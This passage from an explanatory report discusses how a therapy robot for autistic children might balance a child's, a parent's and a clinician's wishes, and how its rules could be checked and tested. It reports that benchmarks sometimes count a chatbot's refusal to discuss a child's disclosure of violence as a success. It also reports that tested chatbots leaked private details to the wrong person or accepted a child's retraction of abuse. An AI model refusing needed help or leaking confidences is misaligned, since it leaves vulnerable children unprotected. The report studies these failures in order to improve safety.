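| Silence | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

With the first set of weights, the summary gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 and wins. With the second set, the transcript gets 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.82 and wins, so his mother reads everything. Only the weights differ between the two columns; each person's preferences are the same. If the boy's weight stays at 0.1, the transcript wins once his mother's weight passes about 0.47.

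Whoever sets the weights therefore has a great deal of power. A manufacturer would set them for thousands of families it has never met, and has a commercial reason to favour the parent who pays. A parent or clinician would be setting their own weight. The idea of evolving capacities suggests that the child's weight should rise with age, but doesn't give a number for a nine-year-old. A clinic could propose the weights, agree them with the family before the first session and prevent anyone from changing them alone. Few parents could say whether a weight of 0.2 was fair, so it would be more useful to show them what the robot would do with those weights in a dozen situations.

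The scores are just as hard to justify. A score of 1 marks the top of each person's own scale, so the boy and his mother could both score 1 even if he would be mortified by her reading the transcript and she is only mildly curious about it. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether anyone can compare the strength of two people's preferences, and there is no agreed unit for doing so. Multiplying all the mother's scores by a number has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying her weight by it. With the first set of weights, someone would have to multiply her scores by almost five before the transcript ranked first, so that result, unlike some others, doesn't depend on a very exact comparison.

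Another method ignores the weights and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is 0 for the transcript, 0.6 for the summary and 0 for silence, so the summary wins. But this method still compares scores between people, and one person can block a compromise. If the mother scored the summary at 0, all three options would tie.

In the variant, the second set of weights is dangerous because it gives seven-tenths of the total weight to someone who may be hitting the boy, or may be afraid of the person who is. The list of options also lacks the one he needs, which is to tell someone outside the home. Suppose the designer adds it, and it scores 1 for the boy, 1 for the clinician and 0 for a mother who doesn't want outsiders involved. With the second set of weights it gets only 0.3, far below the transcript. With the first set it gets 0.8 and wins, but a child's protection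 from violence shouldn't depend on how someone set the weights.

### Authority divided by subject

Under this arrangement, the parent decides whether the child enrols, the child decides whether to take part, and the clinician chooses the exercises. Nobody has to compare the strength of the three people's wishes, and many clinics already work similarly.

Dividing decisions by subject works well for the boy's exercises. He can stop today, the clinician can decide what to offer him instead, and his mother can send the robot back. But the subjects overlap. If the boy stops every eye-contact exercise, he has in effect changed the clinician's plan. The clinician can also limit the boy's decision by prescribing nothing else, which leaves him to choose between eye contact and no therapy.

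Authority over his complaint is harder to assign. The complaint concerns taking part, the exercises and something his mother wants to know, so the child, the parent and the clinician could all claim authority over it. The adults could agree that his private words belong to him and that facts about the session, such as the number of exercises he did, belong to everyone. But in the variant, the robot may then tell nobody about the hitting. Giving his mother authority over his words instead would mean she hears first. Neither the child nor the parent should decide whether to make a safeguarding report, so dividing authority between the three also requires a rule that overrides the division.

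### Firm limits with escalation

A firm limit applies whatever the principals want. For example, the robot must stop an exercise when the child asks. If a child says that someone at home hurts him, the robot must not tell anyone in the household first. If it isn't clear whether a limit applies, the robot passes the decision to a named human.

In the invented case, the robot would stop and keep the boy's complaint private. In the variant, it would alert the clinician, regardless of what his mother had asked to be told.

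Firm limits can't settle most everyday questions, such as which game comes first. Escalation also takes up people's time, and if the robot sends the clinician every complaint, the clinician will soon stop reading the alerts. It therefore makes sense to keep the limits few and combine them with another form of rule. Divided authority could cover the ordinary running of the sessions. A weighted sum might be good enough for choosing a time of day that suits a tired child and a busy parent, where a poor choice does little harm.

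### Writing a rule that a robot can follow

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are one way to turn such decisions into software. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", followed by exceptions that begin with "unless".

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot still opens them.

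*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for writing such rules. A team first lists what the robot can detect and do. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, users and others then choose the principles that matter and find something observable to stand for each one, such as a person's spoken agreement for autonomy. After that, they write the rules, check them, build them into the robot and test the result.

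A rule for what the boy confides might look like this:

```
when ChildConfides then KeepWordsPrivate
  unless childWantsToTell then HelpChildTell
  unless possibleHarm then AlertNamedClinician within 1 minute
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are events (things that happen or that the robot does), and words that begin with a small letter are measures (facts the robot can check). When the boy says he hates the exercises and doesn't want to tell anyone, neither exception applies, so his words stay private. When he says that an adult at home hits him, the last exception applies and the robot alerts the clinician. His mother's standing request isn't in the rule, so it can't change the outcome.

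The order of the exceptions matters because the robot follows the last one that applies. If the boy mentions the hitting and also says he would like to tell his mother, both exceptions apply, and the robot alerts the clinician. If the order were reversed, the robot would help him tell his mother before anyone had checked whether that was safe.

"Unless" can also be ambiguous. Logicians often read "A unless B" as "A or B, or both", which on its own would allow the robot to open the curtains while the user is undressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) therefore replaces "unless" with "if", "then" and "else". In that form, the boy's rule would start with the most serious condition: if there may be harm, alert the clinician; else, if he wants to tell someone, help him; else, keep his words private. A parent would probably also find this version easier to check.

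Most of the difficulty is in setting the measure possibleHarm, because software has to decide from a child's words whether it is true. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a measure can have more than two values, so a designer could use "no", "unclear" and "likely", and have the robot alert a person for either of the last two.

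In one of Calinescu's examples, a sensible exception went wrong. The team worked on rules for a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. If the robot found someone on the floor, it had to call for emergency help, unless the person didn't assent. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never have called for the people who needed help most. The team changed the exception to cover only responsive people, and the robot then needed a way to check whether someone was responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?"

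A therapy robot following the rule "continue the exercise unless the child objects" would wrongly carry on with a child who can't object in a way the robot recognises. The team writing the rule would have to decide what counts as objecting for each child.

They must also decide how long an answer lasts. Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person may need to renew consent only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions many times a second. The robot can't ask the boy before filming every frame, so if he agrees on Monday, it needs a rule for whether to ask again on Tuesday.

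Engineers can run these rules as a separate layer that blocks or requires certain actions, whatever the rest of the software proposes. A clinic could then change a rule without retraining the robot. The layer would be particularly useful with a language model, because it could send an alert even if the model had just promised the boy to keep his secret. Someone would still have to stop the model from making that promise. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes clear that the rules govern how a robot responds to particular situations, not what it is for. They could make the robot stop an eye-contact exercise, but people would still have to decide whether eye contact was a good goal.

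### Learning the rules from people

Engineers can have software learn some of the rules from people's judgements instead of writing them all themselves. *CONFIDANT* is a privacy controller that sets how freely a social robot may repeat a conversation. It classifies the conversation as open, partly restricted or secret, based on the speakers' relationship, the topic, the emotional tone, the place, the number of listeners, the amount of detail and phrases such as "Don't tell anyone this".

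Its designers wrote or adapted 58 short scenes and asked 174 American adults how private each one was. In one, a robot overhears a girl planning to sneak out to a party, and her father later asks the robot where she is. The software looked for patterns in the answers to 46 scenes and learned, for example, that a slightly negative conversation between two people with a professional relationship should stay secret. On the other 12, it chose the same level of privacy as the participants two-thirds of the time.

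Another 95 adults watched videos of a robot with the controller and a robot that repeated everything. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated respect for privacy at 3.7 for the robot with the controller and 1.7 for the other. Almost any discreet robot would rate better than one that repeats everything, and trust in the robot with the controller averaged only 2.9, just below the middle of the scale.

CONFIDANT might work reasonably well for the boy's complaint, because "don't tell my mum" is the kind of phrase it checks for. It would probably fail on the variant. A frightened child who describes being hit may speak unhappily, in private, to one listener, and beg it not to tell. Those are also signs of an ordinary secret, so the software could well keep the disclosure private. The designers left out conversations about abuse to avoid upsetting participants, so the software had no examples of them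 to learn from. No children took part either. A learned controller of this kind could handle small confidences, but only if a written rule about possible harm overrides it.

Multi-principal assistance games are a more ambitious approach. In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person but starts without information about what that person wants, and infers it from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to several people who want different things. The machine estimates how much each person values the possible outcomes, then looks for the outcome with the highest total value.

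People who know this have a reason to exaggerate. In the worked example, with the first set of weights, the boy could claim that a summary was as bad for him as a transcript. His score for the summary would drop from 0.6 to 0, the summary's total would fall from 0.69 to 0.39, and silence would have the highest total, at 0.53. His mother couldn't do the same, because even if she scored the summary at 0, its total would still be higher than the transcript's.

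The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that, roughly, a method of choosing that never rewards people for misrepresenting their wishes must limit the choice to two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these two kinds. The robot could hold a vote between only the transcript and silence, which would give nobody a reason to lie. But the mother and the clinician would outvote the boy, and the robot could no longer offer the summary, which suits the three of them better.

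Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from choices that have real consequences for the person who makes them, because that person then loses something by misleading the machine. In their example with three voters and three options, a voter who cares only about the group's decision can gain from misrepresentation for a third of the possible preferences. When the voter's own choice matters just as much to them, the share falls to a ninth.

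A clinic could apply this to adults. A mother who asks for twenty exercises a day could sit through them with her son for a week, which would make her request better evidence of how much she values them. It would be wrong to apply this to the boy if that meant making him give up a favourite game each time he refused. Letting him choose freely between several exercises and noting which ones he picks would be fairer, though his choices might still be hard to interpret. The robot also could not learn that it should report violence just by observing a family's preferences.

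### The hierarchy inside a language model

A robot that talks through a commercial language model also depends on the rules the model's developer has trained it to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm.

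OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The highest, "root-level" instructions come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged from earlier versions.

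This fixed ranking applies to roles such as developer and user, rather than to child, parent and clinician. In a therapy robot, the robot company is normally the developer and the child is the user. The parent who pays for the robot and the clinician who wrote the protocol have no rank unless they are using it themselves. Their wishes usually reach the model through the company's instructions, which outrank the child's.

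So if the company turned the mother's request into an instruction to report everything, the model would probably follow it despite the boy's plea not to tell her. A root-level rule might still help him. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis at that level on not exposing private personal information, but it isn't obvious that telling a parent would count. The hierarchy also governs only the model, so it wouldn't stop other software in the robot from sending a transcript to the mother's phone.

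OpenAI's separate principles for users under 18 put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. In the variant, they would favour the boy's safety over his mother's curiosity. But they are written for teenagers, and ChatGPT accepts users only from the age of 13, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's safety policies for outside developers are also about teenagers. A company that puts the model in a robot for a nine-year-old therefore has to write much of the guidance itself, including whom to alert.

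The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts Anthropic, "operators" (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users in a similar order. Operators may restrict how Claude helps users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests, for instance by having it manipulate them. Claude is supposed to treat a user as an adult unless there are signs that the user is a child, in which case it should adjust what it says. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

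That last protection belongs to the user, not the customer, so it suits a child who uses a robot but doesn't pay for it. It would count against a robot acting hurt to keep the boy at his exercises. It gives less clear guidance on the transcript, since his mother could sincerely say that reading it was in his interests. A model that relies on judgement may handle an unusual case better than a list of rules would, but a clinician can't predict its answer as easily.

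Both developers leave room for a robot company to write more specific instructions, and these should include examples of hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do when its principles conflict. For the robot, an example in which a child describes a beating and then takes it back would be more useful than one in which the child calmly describes it and asks for help, because the right response is less obvious.

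### Asking the child, the parent and the clinician

Whatever form the rules take, someone has to find out what the child, parent and clinician want. Zhong and Schmiedel's study is a useful model, although it took place in a Swiss nursing home. The robot they had in mind would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Like the boy's robot, it would serve someone who might refuse a therapy that other people think is good for them.

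Zhong and Schmiedel recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They interviewed each person for 30 to 45 minutes, going through the robot's six tasks one at a time, from receiving the assignment to handing the resident over. For each task, they first asked what mattered to the person, both now and with a robot. They then laid out 14 cards, each defining a value such as privacy or calmness, and asked the person to pick the three most important and explain why. Afterwards they held two 90-minute focus groups, one mainly for staff and one for residents, who could try out a real robot.

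Starting with open questions was worthwhile because participants raised eight values that weren't on the cards, including collaboration and humour. Going task by task also revealed disagreements that a general question would have missed. Everyone accepted that a resident could refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. Staff also wanted to be told about refusals. For residents walking back alone, one caregiver put safety first because some residents couldn't judge the danger.

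Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should explain the benefits of therapy, accept a refusal and then notify staff. This would suit the boy who hates his exercises, provided he knows that the robot reports refusals. They also suggest that if a resident seems unwell, the robot should ask permission before telling anyone. This would be unsafe in the variant, because a frightened child may say no. The researchers proposed these compromises themselves and didn't test them.

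How often people mentioned each value may be a poor guide to how much weight a designer should give it. Competence came up most and autonomy much less, but Zhong and Schmiedel think this was partly because autonomy matters mainly when someone refuses, whereas safety matters throughout. A value that comes up only when a child refuses may still deserve more weight than one that comes up all day.

Children need other ways to answer. *Social Robot Scenarios for Real-World Child and Family Care Settings* (Neerincx, 2022) describes a Dutch project that used focus groups and card sorting with 12 professionals and 5 parents, and drawing, writing, theatre and robot programming with 50 schoolchildren aged 8 to 12. The children liked the theatre best. They were not specifically autistic, though, and some autistic children find pretend play difficult. A boy who finds it difficult could instead sort photographs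 of the robot, his mother and his clinician into "can know" and "can't know", or press a real stop button and say whether he liked what happened next.

It would be better to ask the child, parent and clinician separately first. In the museum workshops with the robot Haru, the parents' views dominated the joint answers. In the nursing home, a care worker sat in on the residents' focus group, which may have made it harder for the residents to criticise the care. The boy should be able to talk about his exercises without his mother or the clinician who chose them in the room. His sister might have views too. The nursing home residents' relatives objected to the robot having information about the residents' families, which nobody would have learned by asking only the residents and staff.

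### What remains when they disagree

Changing the design can resolve some disagreements. Zhong and Schmiedel describe another study, in which a robot filmed older people in the bathroom to detect falls. The medical staff wanted the robot to stop filming when a person asked, while the caregivers thought they needed to keep watch. The researchers then designed software that analysed people's joint movements without storing the pictures. The boy's mother might want transcripts only because the clinic never tells her anything, and a weekly phone call might satisfy her.

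Other disagreements are about what matters. The mother may believe that a nine-year-old should have no secrets from his parents, and the clinician may believe that therapy can't work without some. More interviews or a better formula won't resolve that disagreement. Calinescu and colleagues say that designers still need methods for negotiating such conflicts, and criteria for deciding when to stop.

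The family could try a provisional rule for a month, as long as it is safe and they can undo it. A summary meets that condition better than a transcript, because the mother can ask for more later but can't unread what she has read. If they can't agree on who should hear the boy's secrets, they could limit the robot to games that don't invite him to talk about himself. It would still need the rule about possible harm in case he did so anyway.

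If they won't accept even that, they can do without the robot. Calinescu's team lists unresolved disagreement as one reason to cancel a project, and considers cancelling a good result when the robot would otherwise violate people's norms. The boy could practise with a person instead, so the clinic shouldn't agree to full transcripts just to keep the family enrolled.

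## How can the rules be tested?

A rule can fail because it contradicts another rule, or because the robot misreads what is happening. It can also work as intended and still upset a child. Software can find contradictions in minutes, whereas a trial takes months and exposes autistic children to whatever mistakes remain. It therefore makes sense to run the faster tests first, and to try the robot with children only after it has passed them.

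### Checking the rules against each other

Suppose the clinic in the invented case writes two SLEEC rules about the boy's words:

```
R1 when ParentAsks then SendTranscript within 1 hour
R2 when ChildConfides then not SendTranscript within 7 days
```

R1 gives the child's mother access to transcripts, and R2 gives him a week of confidentiality. The robot can follow either rule, but not always both. If he confides something on Monday and she asks for the transcript on Tuesday, R1 requires the robot to send it within the hour and R2 forbids this until the following Monday.

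This clash is obvious in a list of two rules but would be easy to miss in a list of fifty. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates such rules into formal logic and searches for a situation in which no robot could obey them all. If it finds one, it shows the sequence of events. In a preliminary study, eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules, and the checks found 40 problems.

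The tool also finds redundant rules, rules that prevent the robot from doing what it needs to do, and gaps that let it do something it shouldn't. To find gaps, people first have to write down what must never happen. The clinic might write "a child reports being hit and nobody outside the home hears about it". The tool would find that this can happen even if the robot obeys both R1 and R2, so the clinic needs a third rule requiring the robot to alert the clinician. A blanket ban on repeating anything a child says would be too strict, because it would prevent that alert.

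The clinic could remove the clash by adding an exception to R1, so that the robot sends a summary instead of a transcript whenever the boy has confided something. But a mother who normally gets a transcript will guess from a summary that her son has told the robot a secret. The tool can't detect this problem unless somebody has listed it as a harm. Always sending a summary avoids both the clash and the clue to the mother.

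Some clashes depend on timing. In Calinescu and colleagues' rules for a home-care robot, the robot must not call for help for four minutes if someone falls and refuses it. It must also call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off a minute after the fall, the robot can't obey both rules. Shortening the ban to one minute solved this. Permission can also change while the robot is busy. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, a patient's new consent settings forbid outdoor tracking that has already started. Stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient's vital signs, so the software gets stuck. The same problem could arise if, halfway through an exercise, the boy withdrew his permission to film.

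Engineers can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In an example from Calinescu's team, the robot doesn't respond to a fall until it has abandoned its current task, so it calls for help too late. A therapy robot that finishes its praise routine before sending an alert would have a similar fault.

All these checks assume that the robot can detect when a child has confided something or may be in danger. Someone has to talk to the robot to test this.

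### Testing who may know what

Testers can give the robot a scripted scenario with a known right answer, then change one detail at a time, such as who asks, how old the child is, how the child speaks or who is at risk.

In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people in a text conversation, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. Their four types of scenario varied in whether anyone needed the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. These types are a useful way to organise tests of the rules, and the examples below adapt them to the boy's robot.

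| Is the information needed here? | Who asks? | Invented example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Someone with no role | A visiting cousin asks what the boy tells the robot | Withhold |
| No | Someone with a role elsewhere | His teacher asks about his therapy at a birthday party | Withhold |
| Yes | The wrong person | The boy says an adult at home hits him, and his stepfather offers to pass his words on to the clinic | Withhold |
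| Yes | The right person | The clinician asks what he said | Share |

A fair test has to include cases in which the robot should tell someone. A robot that never tells anyone anything gets three of the four cases right but fails the one in which telling someone could protect the child.

All four language models in the study shared information with the right person every time, but sometimes gave it to the wrong person when the need was real. In one scenario, a student who was due a refund gave her bank details to a fellow student instead of the billing office. Giving the characters a sceptical personality made them leak less, but some then refused people who were entitled to the information. Making a therapy robot generally suspicious could therefore make it less likely to share information with the clinician.

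These were older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they played people protecting their own details rather than a robot protecting a child's. But newer models alone may not solve the problem. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a benchmark (a standard set of tests) of workplace assistants, where larger models and deeper reasoning didn't solve it. *IDP-Bench* (2026) describes another, in which models that remembered their users often revealed sensitive facts inappropriately. A family robot that remembers conversations needs the same kind of test, with the mother, father and sister each asking about the others.

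### Benchmarks of child safety

Several benchmarks test how chatbots respond to children. One of them, KORA, covers 25 kinds of risk. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed in nearly half the scenarios, but scores rose by 26 points on average when the testers told the model it was talking to a child of a particular age.

*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found the same pattern with questions suited to children aged 7 to 11, the age group of the boy in the invented case. Stating the child's age raised the average score of 13 models by 1.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while hinting that a child was speaking raised it by 0.89. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) also reports that models are less safe with younger simulated users. A robot company can easily put the child's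 age in the model's instructions, though an autistic child's age may be a poor guide to how much he understands.

The benchmark results are less reassuring when the danger is at home. Herlin reports that the models that most often referred children to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to be the safest overall. But Arif and colleagues looked separately at 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult outside the situation. A test that gives a point for any mention of a trusted adult would therefore give one to a dangerous reply in the variant of the invented case.

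Many tests also count a refusal as a success. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked child-safety practitioners to judge chatbots' replies, and criticised evaluations that assume refusal is appropriate without checking. If the boy says that someone hits him and the robot answers that it can't discuss violence, the robot would pass such a test without having helped him.

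*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* traces this problem to the categories that safety systems use. None of the 17 sets of categories it examined had one for a child who reveals harm by another person. Child abuse appeared often, but as something a model shouldn't write about or help with. The paper also reports a test of five short scripts on six chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies contained the kind of open question that child interviewers recommend. When a child mentioned harm in passing while asking for homework help, none of the chatbots recognised it by the paper's standard. When a child described violence and then took it back, three of the six accepted the retraction. Thirty replies are too few to rank the chatbots, but the scripts resemble the way children often disclose abuse, so they would be a good start for testing a robot.

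### Changing only the child's answer

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may offer the most useful test design for a therapy robot. Twelve clinicians helped create 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in conversations with a chatbot. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different answer from the teenager. In one copy the teenager might agree to talk to a parent, and in another refuse. Because the copies were identical up to that point, comparing them showed what difference the answer made.

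The team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including some from autumn 2026. The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the safety criteria that applied, or 24.9 per cent with instructions that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. With these instructions, the chatbots encouraged emotional dependence much less, but they still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time. Without the instructions, user pushback against a limit raised failures on mental-health diagnosis by about 12 percentage points.

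Some chatbots also save the reasoning they produce before a reply. When that reasoning missed a risk altogether, 66 per cent of the replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, 58 per cent still failed. When it included a full plan, 14 per cent failed. Testers therefore need to check that the alert reaches the clinician's phone, as well as whether the robot recognises danger.

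Testers could copy the boy's conversation with the robot just after the robot says it will tell Dr Novak. In one copy he agrees. In others he begs the robot not to, says he was joking, goes silent or asks to play a game. The robot should send the alert in every copy.

Another language model graded the replies in Mock's study. Where a majority of clinicians agreed on a judgement, the model matched them 91 per cent of the time, but most of those judgements concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the quality of relevant replies, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This level of agreement is good enough for finding weak spots in thousands of conversations, but people should check every serious failure and a sample of the passes.

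Unlike in robot therapy, the children in these benchmarks type fluently and talk to the chatbot alone, with no mother who has asked to know everything and no clinician who has prescribed ten exercises. The benchmarks also don't test whether a robot would misread a child who turns away from the table. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like a real one, and that its conversations are too short to show a bond that grows over weeks.

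### Simulating an autistic child

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, built a simulated child from 764 therapy dialogues with 83 autistic children. After each thing the therapist says, the program chooses whether the child gives a relevant answer, gives an irrelevant one, repeats something or doesn't respond. It bases the odds on how real children responded to similar moves. To imitate a particular child, it weights that child's own record at 70 per cent and the whole group's at 30 per cent. The simulated child may also interrupt.

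A robot that can handle only tidy answers would quickly fail with such a child. But the simulation produces only words, so it can't show a child pushing the robot away or hiding under the table. The dialogues were also therapy exercises on set topics, so they are unlikely to contain many secrets. Testers would have to add secrets, along with echolalia, picture-card messages and refusals.

Testing the robot on a simulated child risks testing it against a stereotype. *TD-DPO* (2026) had a clinician score whether the child's answers in a similar simulator fitted the characteristics of autism. An autistic adult might notice different mistakes, such as a simulated child who repeats phrases at random when a real child would repeat them for a reason.

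### False alarms and lucky passes

In an invented example, children have 10,000 conversations with a robot, and 20 contain a real sign of harm. The robot's detector has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 per cent of the real signs, and 98 per cent specificity, meaning it leaves 98 per cent of the other conversations unflagged.

The detector catches 18 real signs and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,980 conversations, or about 200. Only about one in twelve of its roughly 218 alerts is therefore real. Because real signs are rare, most alerts are false even though the detector sounds very accurate.

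Actual detectors can do much worse. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* tested a language model on 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline. The model detected low suicide risk with 93 per cent sensitivity and 49 per cent specificity under one set of instructions, and with 50 per cent sensitivity and 92 per cent specificity under another. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, a word list designed for teenagers' phone messages did better. It caught 86 per cent of the entries about suicide, and 57 per cent of its alerts were correct, even though only 0.44 per cent of all entries were about suicide. This implies a specificity of about 99.7 per cent, which would cut the 200 false alarms in the illustration to about 30. Neither study covered abuse or focused on autistic children.

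Whether 218 alerts are too many depends on who receives them. If 50 families each have one conversation a day, 10,000 conversations take 200 days, and the clinic gets about one alert a day, which a clinician can probably manage. A manufacturer with 50,000 families would get more than 1,000 a day. In Lawrence, Kansas, software that monitors pupils' accounts produced over 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

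The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says* warns that sending such remarks straight to child-protection services would do the most harm to the families those services help least. This is another reason for a clinician to check the remarks first.

The two missed children are harder to find because a missed sign produces no alert. The clinic could read a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations, but it would probably find neither child and would invade many children's privacy. Testers can learn more about misses from scripted conversations in which they know the child describes harm.

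Testers need many scripts to show that failures are rare. A robot that failed 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent test conversations in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). If the robot passes all 300, testers can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 passes without a failure.

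If a child asks the robot to stop once a day and it ignores 1 per cent of those requests, it will fail about once every three months. Small tests can miss much higher failure rates. KORA runs four conversations for each risk when it tests a chatbot app. Passing all four would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 53 per cent, so such a test is good at exposing bad products but can't show that a product is safe.

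The tests also need to be independent, because three hundred rewordings of one script may all succeed or fail for the same reason. The result applies only to children who talk like those in the scripts.

### Rehearsals, panels and pilots

Once the robot passes these tests, adult actors can rehearse with it in a real room. One actor could play the boy and whisper his complaint as another, playing his mother, walks in. A rehearsal can reveal faults that a typed conversation can't, such as the robot reading an alert aloud. Adults should play the children in scenes about abuse, so that no child has to act them out.

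Autistic people, parents and clinicians can then judge recordings of what the robot did. Mock's study has a good procedure for this, in which three clinicians judged each conversation separately, without knowing which chatbot they were reading, and rated it before they saw the automated grade. But no teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were believable. A panel for a therapy robot should include autistic people, among them some who speak little, and should report each group's judgements separately. If nine clinicians approve of how the robot coaxed a child and three autistic adults object, an average would make the objection seem minor.

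A pilot with children can begin with the robot recommending decisions and a clinician making them. The clinic can compare the robot's recommendations with the clinician's decisions before it lets the robot act by itself. A log should record what the robot detected, which rule it applied, what it did and whether anyone overruled it, but needn't contain every word the child said.

The clinic should also set stopping rules before the pilot starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. It might suspend every robot if one tells a possible abuser what a child has said, and suspend a child's sessions if the robot twice continues after the child refuses. Someone outside the project should be able to enforce these rules.

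*Pediatric social robotics in ASD* recommends following children for at least six months, because their initial excitement about a robot usually fades within weeks or months. But a six-month pilot with twenty children, each having three sessions a week, would have only about 1,560 sessions. At the rate in the first illustration, about three of them would contain a real sign of harm, which is far too few to measure how well the robot detects such signs.

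### Taking the robot away as a test

A pilot can show how a child behaves with the robot, but not whether he has learned anything he can use without it. Meng and colleagues, who removed Qrobot from some autistic children's homes, propose removal as a test of this. If a child has been learning to deal with people, he should keep greeting his grandmother and comforting his sister when the robot is gone. If he starts doing these things only after it is removed, the robot may have been taking the place of such contact.

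Taking the robot away can also reveal whether the child has become dependent on it. Researchers could record how often he asks for the robot, whether he can still calm down at bedtime, and how long any distress lasts. The most worrying sign would be that he can no longer do something he could do before the robot arrived.

Extra play with parents might explain some of the gains in Meng's trial. A better trial could add a group that keeps the robot and also gets 20 minutes of shared play a day. If those children improve as much as the children whose robot is removed, the play probably matters more than the removal. The families should also keep usage logs and simple diaries.

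The ethical problem is that researchers take away something that may comfort an anxious child, partly to learn how much he needs it. Meng, Long and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Usability* that the Qrobot trial limited earlier use to three months to reduce the risk from long-term dependence. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't show what happens to a child who has had a robot for two years. Researchers could learn the most about dependence from such children, who might also be hurt the most by losing the robot.

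A clinic can reduce the harm by starting with a planned weekend without the robot. It should tell the child when the robot will come back, practise another way of calming down with him beforehand, and return the robot early if he stays distressed. If he doesn't want to take part, the clinic should respect that, since the test is rarely urgent. Several short breaks would also show how this child responds, which a trial's average can't.

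### What to measure for each person

The clinic should measure the robot's conduct separately from the child's progress, because a boy could get better at taking turns even with a robot that ignores his refusals.

| Measure | Mainly protects | What existing studies report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals after which the robot stopped, and how long it took | Child | DREAM's registered outcomes don't include it; a few trials report distress or dropouts |
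| Share of children who understood who would hear what they said | Child | Henkel's team recorded what children expected, without testing their understanding of a sharing rule |
| Share of necessary disclosures that reached the right person | Child | Ebead and colleagues report an equivalent for simulated adults |
| Share of private remarks the robot correctly withheld | Child | Ebead's team report this for simulated adults too; CONFIDANT's designers compared its privacy levels with adults' choices |
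| Share of agreed summaries that arrived on time and were accurate | Parent | None of the trials discussed here |
| Departures from the protocol, with the reason for each | Clinician | Lai and colleagues report how often software chose the same strategy as a therapist |
| Use of skills with people when the robot is absent | All three | Meng's trial and the Jibo home study |

A person has to count the refusals, from video or by watching the session, because a robot that fails to detect a refusal will also leave it out of its log and could report a perfect record.

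Missed disclosures and unnecessary disclosures need separate scores, because a robot can reduce one by making more of the other. A robot that tells the clinician everything will never miss a necessary disclosure, but it will also share what it should have kept private. The clinic should also list the worst mistakes individually, such as alerting a possible abuser, because a percentage counts every mistake equally.

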